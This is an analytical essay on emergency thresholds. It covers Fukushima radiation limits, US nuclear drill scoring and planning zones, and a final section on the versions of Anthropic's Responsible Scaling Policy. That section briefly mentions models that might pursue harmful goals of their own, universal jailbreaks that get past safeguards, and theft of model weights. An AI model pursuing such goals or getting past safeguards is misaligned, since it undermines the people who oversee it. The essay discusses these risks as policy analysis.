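The National Research Council cites reports that the evacuations kept doses below the threshold for taking iodine, and it treats the question of whether iodine would have helped as irrelevant. This is hard to reconcile with the same chapter's estimate that infants in Namie received thyroid doses of 100 to 200 mSv, since the commission's threshold was 100 mSv. Tablets might have helped those children, though the dose estimates are rough.

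### The limits that changed

| Limit | Old value | New value | Date | Reason given | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body contamination calling for a full wash | 13,000 counts per minute | 100,000 | 14 March 2011 | Little water; cold weather | Could miss high iodine doses in infants |
| Dose to emergency workers | 100 mSv | 250 mSv | 14 March 2011 | Workers would reach the old limit too soon | Ministers opposed a further rise to 500 |
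| School playgrounds | 1 mSv a year, the normal public limit | 3.8 microsieverts an hour, for at most 20 mSv a year | 19 April 2011 | Allow schools to reopen | Too high for children |
| Caesium in grain, meat and vegetables | Advisory values only | 500 becquerels per kg, then 100 for general foods | 17 March 2011; 1 April 2012 | Keep doses from food below 5 mSv a year, then 1 | Changing standards added to distrust |
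| Return to evacuated areas | 1 mSv a year, the normal public limit | 20 mSv a year | 26 December 2011 | Reactors stable; within the international range | 20 times the normal limit |

The contamination level looks like the crudest change. Fukushima's manual set it at 40 becquerels per square centimetre of skin or clothing. With the prefecture's meters, which had a window of 20 square centimetres and detected 58% of the beta rays reaching them, and with half the rays heading away from the meter, that gives

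$$40 \times 20 \times 0.5 \times 0.58 \times 60 \approx 13{,}900$$

counts per minute, which the prefecture took as 13,000. A visiting expert's smaller meter would have shown about 6,000 for the same contamination. On 13 March the local headquarters therefore issued an instruction with 6,000 in it, which never reached the people doing the screening.

Radiation experts sent to help the prefecture persuaded it to move the limit to 100,000, because water was short and showering people in the cold carried its own risks. The committee found no sign of particular discussion of the figure's scientific basis. One reason the experts gave was that 100,000 was the highest reading their meters could show.

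The new level was still defensible as a limit on skin contamination. It corresponded to about 345 becquerels per square centimetre, compared with 10,000 in an IAEA manual. The prefecture also kept a weaker requirement for people between the old and new levels, with staff told to wipe down anyone who measured between 13,000 and 100,000 counts. But the plan had used the old level to trigger both washing and stable iodine, which needed separate thresholds. The safety commission calculated that if all of a child's 13,000 counts came from radioactive iodine inside the body, the dose to the thyroid could be 100 mSv. The commission advised against the change on 14 March for that reason, then accepted it on 19 March after another request from radiation specialists.

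International guidance, which allowed 500 or even 1,000 mSv for urgent rescue work, also supported the change for emergency workers. On 17 March Kan's adviser Goshi Hosono proposed 500 mSv, so that the limit wouldn't stop the effort to cool the fuel. The defence minister opposed this, the minister responsible for the police was also negative or cautious, and Kan dropped the proposal. The government later returned the limit to 100 mSv.

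Six workers exceeded even the raised limit of 250 mSv. The highest dose was 678 mSv, of which 590 came from radioactive material inside the man's body. Some of the six had worn dust masks that didn't stop iodine, and all had worked near emergency doors that let in outside air. TEPCO was also short of dosimeters, because the tsunami had ruined most of its 5,000. For about two weeks only the leader of each work group wore one, so the raised limit gave workers little protection. Another TEPCO plant had sent 500 dosimeters, but they sat unused in the emergency building until 31 March because their chargers had gone to the wrong site.

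### Playgrounds and the 20 mSv year

The education ministry derived its playground guide by assuming that a child spent eight hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden house, which lets in 40% of the outdoor radiation:

$$3.8 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 3.8 \times 16 \approx 54.7$$

microsieverts a day, or 20 mSv a year. Above 3.8 microsieverts an hour, schools were to limit time in the playground to about an hour a day.

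Toshiso Kosako, a University of Tokyo professor whom the government had appointed as an adviser on 16 March, resigned at the end of April. He judged 20 mSv unacceptable for children, who are more sensitive to radiation. His resignation badly damaged public trust.

On 12 May the ministry published a more realistic estimate that allowed for concrete classrooms, the decay of the fallout and time spent in less contaminated places. It came to 9.99 mSv in the first year, including 2.56 mSv that a child had already received. On the ministry's assumptions, only about 1.3 mSv would come from time at school, so closing playgrounds would have reduced these children's exposure only slightly. The more important question was whether they should go on living in the area, which a guide for schools couldn't settle. Under public pressure the ministry adopted a long-term goal of 1 mSv a year for schools.

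The government also gave two explanations for the number. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, suggests choosing a level between 20 and 100 mSv during an emergency and between 1 and 20 mSv a year afterwards. The ministry's document took 20 from the second range, where it is the loosest value. The education minister, Yoshiaki Takagi, told parliament that the starting point had been the strictest value in the first range. He later told the committee that he had wanted to ease residents' anxiety and had not changed the policy.

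### Limits that fit what was possible

Critics thought the government was adjusting its limits to what it could manage or afford, and they were largely right that practical constraints affected the limits. The range of the meters influenced one limit, and the need to keep people working at the plant influenced another. Strictly applying the normal 1 mSv limit would have meant evacuating or cleaning about 13,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Connecticut.

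But the ICRP asks governments to consider feasibility, because protective measures also do harm. The government also used the same threshold for relocation and return, moving people out above 20 mSv a year and letting them back below it, with 1 mSv as a long-term goal. It made food limits stricter, so it did not simply loosen whatever was inconvenient.

The international range is a weaker defence of the specific figure, because 5 mSv also falls within a range of 1 to 20 mSv. A government is supposed to choose a limit within the range by comparing the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. Callen and Homma, who are generally sympathetic to higher limits, say nobody made that comparison before choosing 20 mSv for relocation. The limit may have been reasonable, but the government couldn't show residents how it had chosen it. If the government had made the comparison before the accident, Kosako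 could at least have objected while there was time to change the number.

### Deaths from the evacuation

The case for tolerating some radiation rests heavily on what happened at Futaba Hospital, about 5 kilometres from the plant. On 12 March five buses evacuated 209 patients who could walk. The town assumed the hospital was empty, but about 130 patients remained, many of them bedridden, along with 98 residents of a nursing home next door.

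Soldiers arrived on the 14th and took the nursing-home residents and 34 patients to a health centre for contamination screening, because shelters would not accept anyone who had not been screened. The soldiers then drove most of the group to a high school in Iwaki. The whole journey took about ten hours and covered more than 200 kilometres. Staff at the school had not been told that the patients were bedridden and at first refused to take them. By the time people began helping the patients off the buses, eight of the 30 from the hospital were dead.

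A dose limit interrupted the next rescue. On 15 March the dosimeter alarms of a military medical unit began to sound. Five of the unit's nurses were women, for whom the limit was 5 mSv, so the unit left with 47 patients. A second team took seven more and wrongly reported that the hospital was empty. Another 35 patients waited until after midnight, and five of them were dead when they reached a shelter. Nobody can say how many would have lived if the first unit had stayed, but here officials kept to a limit when relaxing it might have saved lives.

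The parliamentary inquiry counted 51 deaths from the unsafe evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes, according to Callen and Homma. The National Research Council cites a study that followed 1,770 elderly people moved from institutions within 20 kilometres of the plant and estimated 109 more deaths than normal, or about one in 16 of those moved. On the usual estimate, a dose of 100 mSv adds about one in 200 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, and less for the very old.

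These deaths are a strong argument against moving frail people in a hurry with no doctor, no suitable vehicle and no bed at the destination. They are much weaker evidence about whether a healthy family should have stayed in Iitate, or a child in a school where the dose rate was 3.8 microsieverts an hour. They also don't show that the hospital should have stayed open, since in those first days nobody knew how bad the releases would become.

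### The American 50 miles

On 16 March the US government advised its citizens within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant to leave. Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres and telling those between 20 and 30 kilometres away to shelter indoors. US emergency plans provide for evacuation within ten miles of a reactor, so the advice covered 25 times the area that a US plant has to plan to evacuate.

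American officials feared that the accident would get worse, and especially that the pool holding used fuel at Unit 4 had run dry. According to the IAEA, an inspection that same day indicated that the pool still held water, and later analysis showed that the fuel had stayed covered. The advice was reasonable for a government that couldn't verify this and had relatively few citizens to move. Japan would have had to move far more people, many of whom had just survived an earthquake. The difference in advice alarmed Japanese residents within 50 miles of the plant whose government had told them they could stay.

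Radiation doses exceeded some protective guides more than 30 kilometres from the Fukushima plant, almost twice the radius of the US emergency planning zone. The National Research Council therefore recommended that US authorities check whether their plans could be extended that far.

### Where the four inquiries differ

The parliamentary commission, which reported in July 2012 and could demand documents, was the harshest of the inquiries. It called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also found that Japan's preparations for a nuclear accident would have been inadequate even without an earthquake and tsunami. The government committee was more cautious about assigning blame but better at establishing who had received which fax. This matters here because, in several cases, people who appeared to have decided to ignore a threshold had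 never received the message.

The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, which ran the independent inquiry, had no legal powers, and TEPCO declined to cooperate with it. The foundation relied more on interviews with politicians and officials, and it criticised Kan's personal interventions and the government's vague explanations of risk.

The IAEA's 2015 report concentrates on technical and organisational failings. A summary by GreenFacts attributes the uneven use of iodine mainly to a lack of detailed arrangements, which fits the government committee's account. The agency also notes that its 2007 mission found no Japanese legal requirements for accidents worse than those the plants were designed for. All four inquiries found fault with preparations for severe accidents. Poor preparation is the most likely reason the plan had no threshold for contaminated villages and a zone of only 10 kilometres.

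Greenpeace's *IAEA Fukushima Daiichi Accident, Summary Report by the Director General* (2015) accuses the IAEA of presenting uncertainties as facts and ignoring critical evidence. Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power, but it points out that the IAEA itself describes the residents' dose estimates as highly uncertain. The argument that staying two extra months in the north-west did little harm depends on those estimates.

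## Nuclear drills, inspections and minor emergencies

Nuclear accidents test an emergency plan once in a generation, but operators in American control rooms apply emergency action levels to real events every year and practise using them far more often. This experience shows fairly well whether operators can read the rules and apply them in time. It shows much less about whether anyone would order an expensive evacuation, since ordering one in a drill costs nothing.

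### Fifteen minutes without power

A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it shuts down. The power normally comes from the grid, with diesel generators as the backup. For a running reactor, the industry guidance NEI 99-01 sets these action levels for a loss of power to the safety equipment:

| Class | State of the power supply |
|---|---|
| Unusual event | No off-site power for 15 minutes |
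| Alert | Only one source left, on or off site, for 15 minutes |
| Site area emergency | No source at all for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | No source at all, and either little chance of restoring one within a time set for the plant, or signs that the core is losing its cooling |

Suppose a storm cuts the grid connection at 2:00 pm and the diesels start. Alarms and voltage meters in the control room show the loss at once. At 2:15 the outage has lasted long enough to count as an unusual event, and the shift manager must declare one. The NRC expects the assessment to take place during those 15 minutes, not afterward. The plant must then notify the state and county within another 15 minutes, by 2:30, and the NRC by 3:15.

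A final rule from the NRC (2011) turned the 15-minute limit for classifying an emergency from guidance into a requirement. Operators may not use the limit as a grace period for repairs that would avoid a declaration. An engineer who is five minutes from restoring power can always make a good case for waiting, so the drafters were right to rule this out in advance.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia went through the third row of the table on 20 March 1990, when a truck backed into a support in the switchyard at 9:20 am. Unit 1 was down for refuelling, with one of its two diesels in pieces for maintenance. The other diesel started and stopped twice. Staff declared a site area emergency at 9:40 and got the diesel running 36 minutes after the power failed, by which time the reactor's cooling water had warmed from about 32°C to 58°C. The network for alerting nearby authorities had lost power too, so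 some of them heard late. (Under the current guidance, the same loss at a reactor shut down for refuelling is only an alert.)

### Declarations in real events

On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake cut off-site power to the North Anna plant in Virginia. The control room's earthquake panel also lost power, so the shift manager couldn't check the reading against the action level. He used his judgement and declared an alert 12 minutes after the earthquake. The clause that allows judgement can hide reluctance to declare an emergency, but here it let him act without the reading.

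In August 2005, sea grass clogged the cooling-water intake at the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, and the water level fell past the thresholds for an unusual event and then an alert. Staff declared neither at the time, although their instruments showed that the level was low enough. They were busy with the grass, and probably saw the blockage as an operating problem more than an emergency.

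In June 2010, operators at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina declared an alert after a fire-suppression gas escaped into a building, but the company took too long to staff its emergency centres.

The NRC gave both Oyster Creek and Brunswick a "white" finding, the second-lowest of its four colours. A white finding brings extra inspections and some bad publicity, and since 2000 the agency has mostly kept fines for other cases, such as deliberate violations. The penalty for a late declaration is therefore modest, but declaring a low class on time also causes little disruption. An unusual event, for example, doesn't require factories to close or residents to move. Because so little is disrupted, these cases are weak evidence of how well triggers hold under political pressure.

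They also include only failures that somebody noticed. Inspectors can compare an operator's logs with the action levels after an event, so a missed nuclear declaration is easier to find than a missed smog alert, provided the operator kept the logs honestly.

### The 90% pass mark

The NRC's indicator for drills and exercises is the percentage of opportunities over eight quarters that staff handled both accurately and on time. An opportunity is any occasion, in a drill or a real emergency, to classify an event, notify the authorities or recommend protective action. A plant is green at 90% or more, white below that and yellow below 70%. Declaring too high or too low a class counts as a miss, so the score gives operators no reason to err on the side of caution.

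Plants rarely drop out of the green band. Overall ratings are also high, with 85 of 94 operating reactors in the top category for 2024 and better results in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). These ratings cover much more than emergency work, but one reactor flagged for 2025, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, had failed to maintain its public address system.

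A score of 90% is less reassuring for a long accident than for a single step. An accident that climbs through all four classes needs four classifications, four notifications and at least one recommendation. If each independently has a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all nine do is 0.9⁹, or 39%. At 95% it is 63%. One late step need not harm anyone, and mistakes in a real accident probably cluster, but a plant rated green can still easily get something wrong.

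The percentage also rewards plants for running easy drills, which raise the average. NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), a draft for plants under newer and more flexible rules, would count missed objectives instead. One miss in eight quarters would be green and two would be yellow. Easy drills couldn't offset a failure, but each additional drill would be another chance to fail. The draft asks for at least two attempts at each objective, so a plant trying to stay green might make only two. It also lets applicants choose whether real emergencies count, which seems strange.

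Operators mark most of this work themselves. Under the NRC's inspection procedure of July 2026, inspectors watch the full exercise that each plant holds every two years, sit in on the operator's critique, and check what the operator did about weaknesses in earlier drills. This guards reasonably well against generous marking in the full exercise, but inspectors can't watch every simulator session that counts towards the score.

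### Japan's two kinds of trigger

Ministers improvised the evacuation orders during the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan then created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and rewrote its emergency guidelines from October 2012 onward. The first steps now depend on the condition of the plant. In a general emergency, the highest of three classes, people within about 5 kilometres leave immediately, before any radioactive release if possible, and those between 5 and 30 kilometres stay indoors.

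Farther from the plant and later in an emergency, officials are to act on measured dose rates. At 500 microsieverts an hour, they are to move people within hours. At 20 microsieverts an hour, they are to restrict local produce and relocate residents within about a week. In 2014 the NRA also decided not to base evacuation decisions on SPEEDI, the computer forecasts that officials had received but hardly used.

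The new levels would have settled the slowest decision of 2011, which was whether to relocate residents of the north-west. The reading of 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie on 15 March was below the level for immediate evacuation but 16 times the level for relocation. Residents would have had to leave within about a week, but they began to move only after two months.

The lower level is not especially strict. It is more than five times the 3.8 microsieverts an hour that caused the dispute over school playgrounds, although it applies to fresh fallout, which decays quickly at first. Its advantage is that officials chose it in advance and anyone with a working monitor can check whether radiation has exceeded it.

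### The Noto earthquake

On 1 January 2024 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto peninsula, where Hokuriku Electric's Shika plant stands. Both reactors had been idle since 2011, so the fuel was fairly cool. No radiation escaped. The shaking was strong enough to trigger the lowest of Japan's emergency classes automatically. The plant lost two of its five outside power lines, and oil leaked from its transformers. The company first put one leak at about 3,500 litres and later at 19,800.

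As many as 18 of the 116 radiation monitors around the plant stopped sending data, most of them well to the north. Officials can't apply a threshold of 20 microsieverts an hour where they have no reading. They could have sent aircraft or portable monitors, but portable monitors travel by road, and landslides and cracks had blocked seven of the 11 main roads in the evacuation plan.

Sheltering would have been just as hard. The earthquake damaged more than 80,000 homes in Ishikawa prefecture, and many people whose homes were still standing didn't trust them to withstand the aftershocks. If Shika had been running and had suffered a serious accident, many residents might have been unable to leave or stay indoors, even if officials had declared every emergency class on time.

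The NRA revised its sheltering guidance in 2025. People should shelter for about three days at first, after which officials decide whether supplies and the state of the plant allow sheltering to continue. They may go out briefly for essentials such as food or medical care. People whose homes are wrecked should go to a nearby public shelter, or leave the area if they can't.

A three-day limit is a clear improvement on the open-ended order of 2011, which lasted ten days. But the NRA kept the basic scheme and left collapsed houses and blocked roads largely to ordinary disaster planning. It argues that a nuclear regulator doesn't build roads, which is true, but the sheltering rule depends on houses that are still standing.

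### Smaller zones in the United States

Japan widened its planning zone from 10 kilometres to 30 after the Fukushima accident. The United States has used ten miles (16 kilometres) since around the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but is moving towards smaller zones.

The first step was the Federal Register's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors and other new technologies* (2023), a rule that lets operators of small and novel reactors size their own emergency planning zones. The zone must cover the area where a person might receive 10 mSv over 96 hours, taking the likelihood of accidents into account, and where people would need prompt measures planned in advance. If that area does not extend beyond the site fence, the zone ends there and the NRC makes no finding on plans for the surrounding area. In *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History*, Lyman (2023), who directs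 nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the decision "reckless" and argued that past disasters showed a workable plan is the key to limiting suffering and loss of life.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to go further in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Emergency planning zones would generally extend two to ten miles, and those for reactors producing less than 300 megawatts of heat could end at the site boundary. Large reactors could also use the flexible rules. An existing plant could apply to shrink its zone if the state, local and tribal authorities agreed. A requirement to describe suitable actions would replace the 50-mile zone for protecting food and water. Instead of submitting state and local response plans, applicants would only have to describe how they had consulted those governments.

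None of this changes the action levels, but it does change what happens when the highest one is reached. At present, declaring a general emergency starts prompt protective action within the zone as a precaution. A two-mile circle has one twenty-fifth the area of a ten-mile one, so the same declaration could lead to far less protective action.

The NRC's case rests partly on evidence that the drafters of the ten-mile zone didn't have in 1978. Later studies of severe accidents suggest that the original analysis was too pessimistic, and evacuation itself can kill, as it did at Futaba Hospital. A petition to the agency went further, estimating that long displacement could cause between 12 and 600 times as many deaths among the public as radiation would, according to PRIA's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025), a summary of the official notice. The width of that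 range mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on the scenario. The agency took up the petition and will also consider whether operators still need to notify the authorities within 15 minutes, a limit based on the assumption that a release could begin within half an hour.

The comparison with international practice is weaker. The NRC points out that the IAEA recommends only 3 to 5 kilometres for immediate precautionary action around large reactors. But the IAEA pairs that inner zone with an outer one of 15 to 30 kilometres, where officials also plan urgent measures in advance, and Japan does the same. The proposal has no such outer zone and relies on plans being able to expand during an accident.

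Evacuations can expand beyond the planned zone, as the 20-kilometre order at Fukushima showed, but the improvised expansion there left patients on buses for ten hours. The NRC concedes that estimates of where low doses would fall can vary by kilometres, and gives this as a reason not to draw the boundary strictly by dose. It seems at least as good a reason to plan for some distance beyond the boundary. The agency's argument is much stronger for a very small reactor with little fuel, where a ten-mile zone would probably waste money.

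No American plant has declared a general emergency since 1979, but the NRC's rules still came under pressure from a May 2025 executive order to overhaul them and from a wish to build reactors faster. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). This pressure doesn't fit the earlier prediction that pressure on a rule peaks after its first costly use, since a long quiet period seems to be enough to make a precaution look wasteful.

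The proposal was not yet final on 1 September, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Outside checks on readiness are also weakening. The proposal would end the requirement that people with no direct responsibility for a plant's emergency programme review all of it, on the grounds that NRC oversight makes this review redundant. *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements* (Frazin, 2026) reports that the commission has voted to let companies lead their own drills against armed attack from 2028. Those drills are separate from the exercises that test classification, but the argument for redundancy gets weaker each time the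 agency hands some of its testing to the companies.

### From the control room to the governor

Severe accidents have been too rare to test directly whether drill scores predict how staff will perform in one. Scores probably predict performance on the routine parts of the response. A shift manager who has classified dozens of simulated power failures is likely to recognise a real one, and the operators at Three Mile Island might have declared an emergency hours earlier if they had practised with the classification scheme adopted after the accident.

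But the score covers only the steps up to the operator's recommendation. The governor or local officials decide whether to evacuate, and in an exercise they may send a deputy, and nobody has to leave home. In the earlier model of the hesitant official, *C* is zero in a drill and a false alarm brings little blame, so officials have little reason to delay. At Three Mile Island, an evacuation would have had real consequences, and the NRC gave Thornburgh conflicting advice.

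Japan had also held drills, but in 2011 its ministers bypassed the planned procedure. A more useful drill would call in the governor or minister without notice and present them with two advisers who disagree and a monitor that has stopped working, though the results would be hard to express as a percentage.

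## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Most evidence on AI capability thresholds comes from documents that AI companies write about themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the longest public record. It published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and listed the changes in each. These versions show what Anthropic promised at each date, but they are weaker evidence of how well it kept those promises, because Anthropic is also the main source on its own compliance.

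### If-then commitments

Anthropic (2026) describes the first policy as a set of if-then commitments that tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

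Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, so it would have to pause if they weren't ready. It hoped this would push its staff to finish the safeguards early, much as an expected ban might push a Delhi haulage firm to replace its trucks. Anthropic says this worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

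The first policy was also fairly specific about testing. Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months, use tests it had named in advance, and spend a set amount of computing power drawing out what a model could do. It also had to leave a margin, so that a model would still be below the threshold after a further sixfold scale-up.

### Version 2.0 and the first admitted lapses

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without first changing the policy. Its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. And some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts.

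The last lapse is the most serious, because testing without those techniques can underestimate a model's abilities. Nothing suggests that Anthropic omitted them to stay under a threshold. The company itself disclosed the lapse and judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

Version 2.0, published at the same time, relaxed several of the requirements that Anthropic had missed. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said, plausibly, that frequent deadlines had forced teams to rush and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. The new version also replaced the named tests with a requirement that Anthropic argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In principle this is stricter, because the company has to show that a model is safe enough rather than just report a score, but Anthropic also judges whether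 its own argument is good enough.

Under the first policy, a model able to copy itself and adapt without human help would have automatically triggered higher safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

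### ASL-3 in May 2025

The policy had its first real test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. This is the best evidence so far that a company can keep to a capability threshold. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards even when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. CAQM, by contrast, had waited to act in November 2024 although Delhi's air was already severe. But Anthropic also says it managed ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", so the episode can't show what the company would do if a threshold required it to stop.

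Anthropic had loosened the policy twice in the previous two months. The change on 14 May, days before the activation, reduced the range of people Anthropic had to be able to stop from stealing the model. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

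Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the biological danger it was concerned about came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. This was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and few employees would be capable of the theft. Anthropic may be right about the probabilities, but a company can patch a jailbreak, while it can't recall stolen weights once somebody has posted them online. Anthropic could also have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. Its changelog doesn't make clear whether it could have met the old requirement in time. If it couldn't, the unrevised policy would have called for a delay.

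The other change came in version 2.1 of 31 March, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have needed tests for ASL-4 by about the time it activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

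### What replaced the pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold, which concerned automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was reducing the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own, but would not by itself have required the company to stop. Anthropic had already published such a report for Opus 4.6 as a precaution. The higher levels carried more demanding requirements.

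Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It keeps capability thresholds but now lists two responses to each. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the second is what every leading developer should do, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's own plan is fairly firm for AI that could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For AI that could automate research, the plan is a list of projects, such as logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

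The duty to delay remains only in Appendix A, which covers "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The table shows what Anthropic must do when it has such a model or will soon have one.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
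| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One of them is close behind with weak safeguards | None |
| Too little to tell | None fixed; Anthropic uses its best judgement |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could adopt it at similar cost, but it does not commit to delaying until it has done so.

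Anthropic has no duty to stop in the situation in the table's third row, which is the one that people worried about a race fear most. The first row may rarely apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, clear evidence of a safe lead will be hard to find, and a pause that ends with the lead would last a few months at most. Appendix A applies to the biological thresholds only if the model is also "highly capable" at research.

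The rules that replaced the pause mostly require Anthropic to explain itself. It must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress. It will try not to make a goal easier simply because it missed the original. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report in which it describes the remaining dangers of its models and argues that the benefits justify them. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

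Anthropic must also get an outside review, but only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. This limit is reasonable up to a point, since outsiders can judge a nearly complete report for themselves. The reviewers must not have a financial stake in Anthropic. They can publish their criticism but can't stop a release.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that it had proved harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

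When a threshold is ambiguous, there is good reason to change how it works but little reason to drop the response to it. In 2025 Anthropic had dealt with the same uncertainty by applying ASL-3 early, much as the shift manager at North Anna declared an alert without a reading.

The second reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

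The third reason was that governments had not stepped in. Anthropic had expected that one company would find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to implement alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. Instead, it says, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. As an example of a safeguard beyond its reach, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, whose highest security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, one level lower, even for AI that could automate research. The SL5 example therefore makes the old policy look less achievable than the new recommendations suggest it was.

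Critics dispute the argument about competition most. Amodei claims that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a company that races to set an example also makes the others race, and that it could set much the same example from second place. He also considers Anthropic's practices "still woefully inadequate", which weakens the case for racing to spread them.

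Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, defended Anthropic's position with rough numbers. A company that thinks the chance of a good outcome is about 80% if it reaches powerful AI first, and only 60% if a competitor does, has what looks like a good reason not to stop alone. But every competitor can believe the same about itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop, even if each would prefer that they all did.

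Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would also let competitors affect the decision, but he would make pausing the default. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research first, using the pause to show China that the US is serious, and resuming only if negotiations fail. Under Appendix A, by contrast, Anthropic continues unless it has good evidence about its competitors.

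### Four more versions by July

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic said, correctly, that it had always been free to pause, so the new sentence created no duty.

The same version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) redefined the threshold for automated research. Some readers had taken "two years of progress in one" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant doubling the rate at which AI itself improves, which is harder. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, the gain *a* from better algorithms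 would have to satisfy

$$3a = 81 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = 27 = 3^3$$

so AI would have to produce three years' worth of better algorithms in one. Anthropic also added a second way to cross the threshold, which applies if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost.

In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raised the threshold again. Suppose AI had been improving by 10 points a year on some scale and would have slowed to 5, but AI's own contribution kept the rate at 10. Under version 3.1 this could have counted as doubling, because 10 is twice 5. Under version 3.4 the rate must also be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, so it would have to reach 20. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch runaway growth, not AI that only makes up for a slowdown. The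 distinction is sensible, but the same threshold determines when Appendix A applies and when Anthropic needs an outside review, so raising it postpones both.

The May revision to the threshold for new biological weapons is harder to judge because it raised the threshold in one respect and lowered it in another. A model used to cross it by giving significant help to a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Now it must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon previously had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19, and now comparable damage is enough.

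### Which changes look like learning

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
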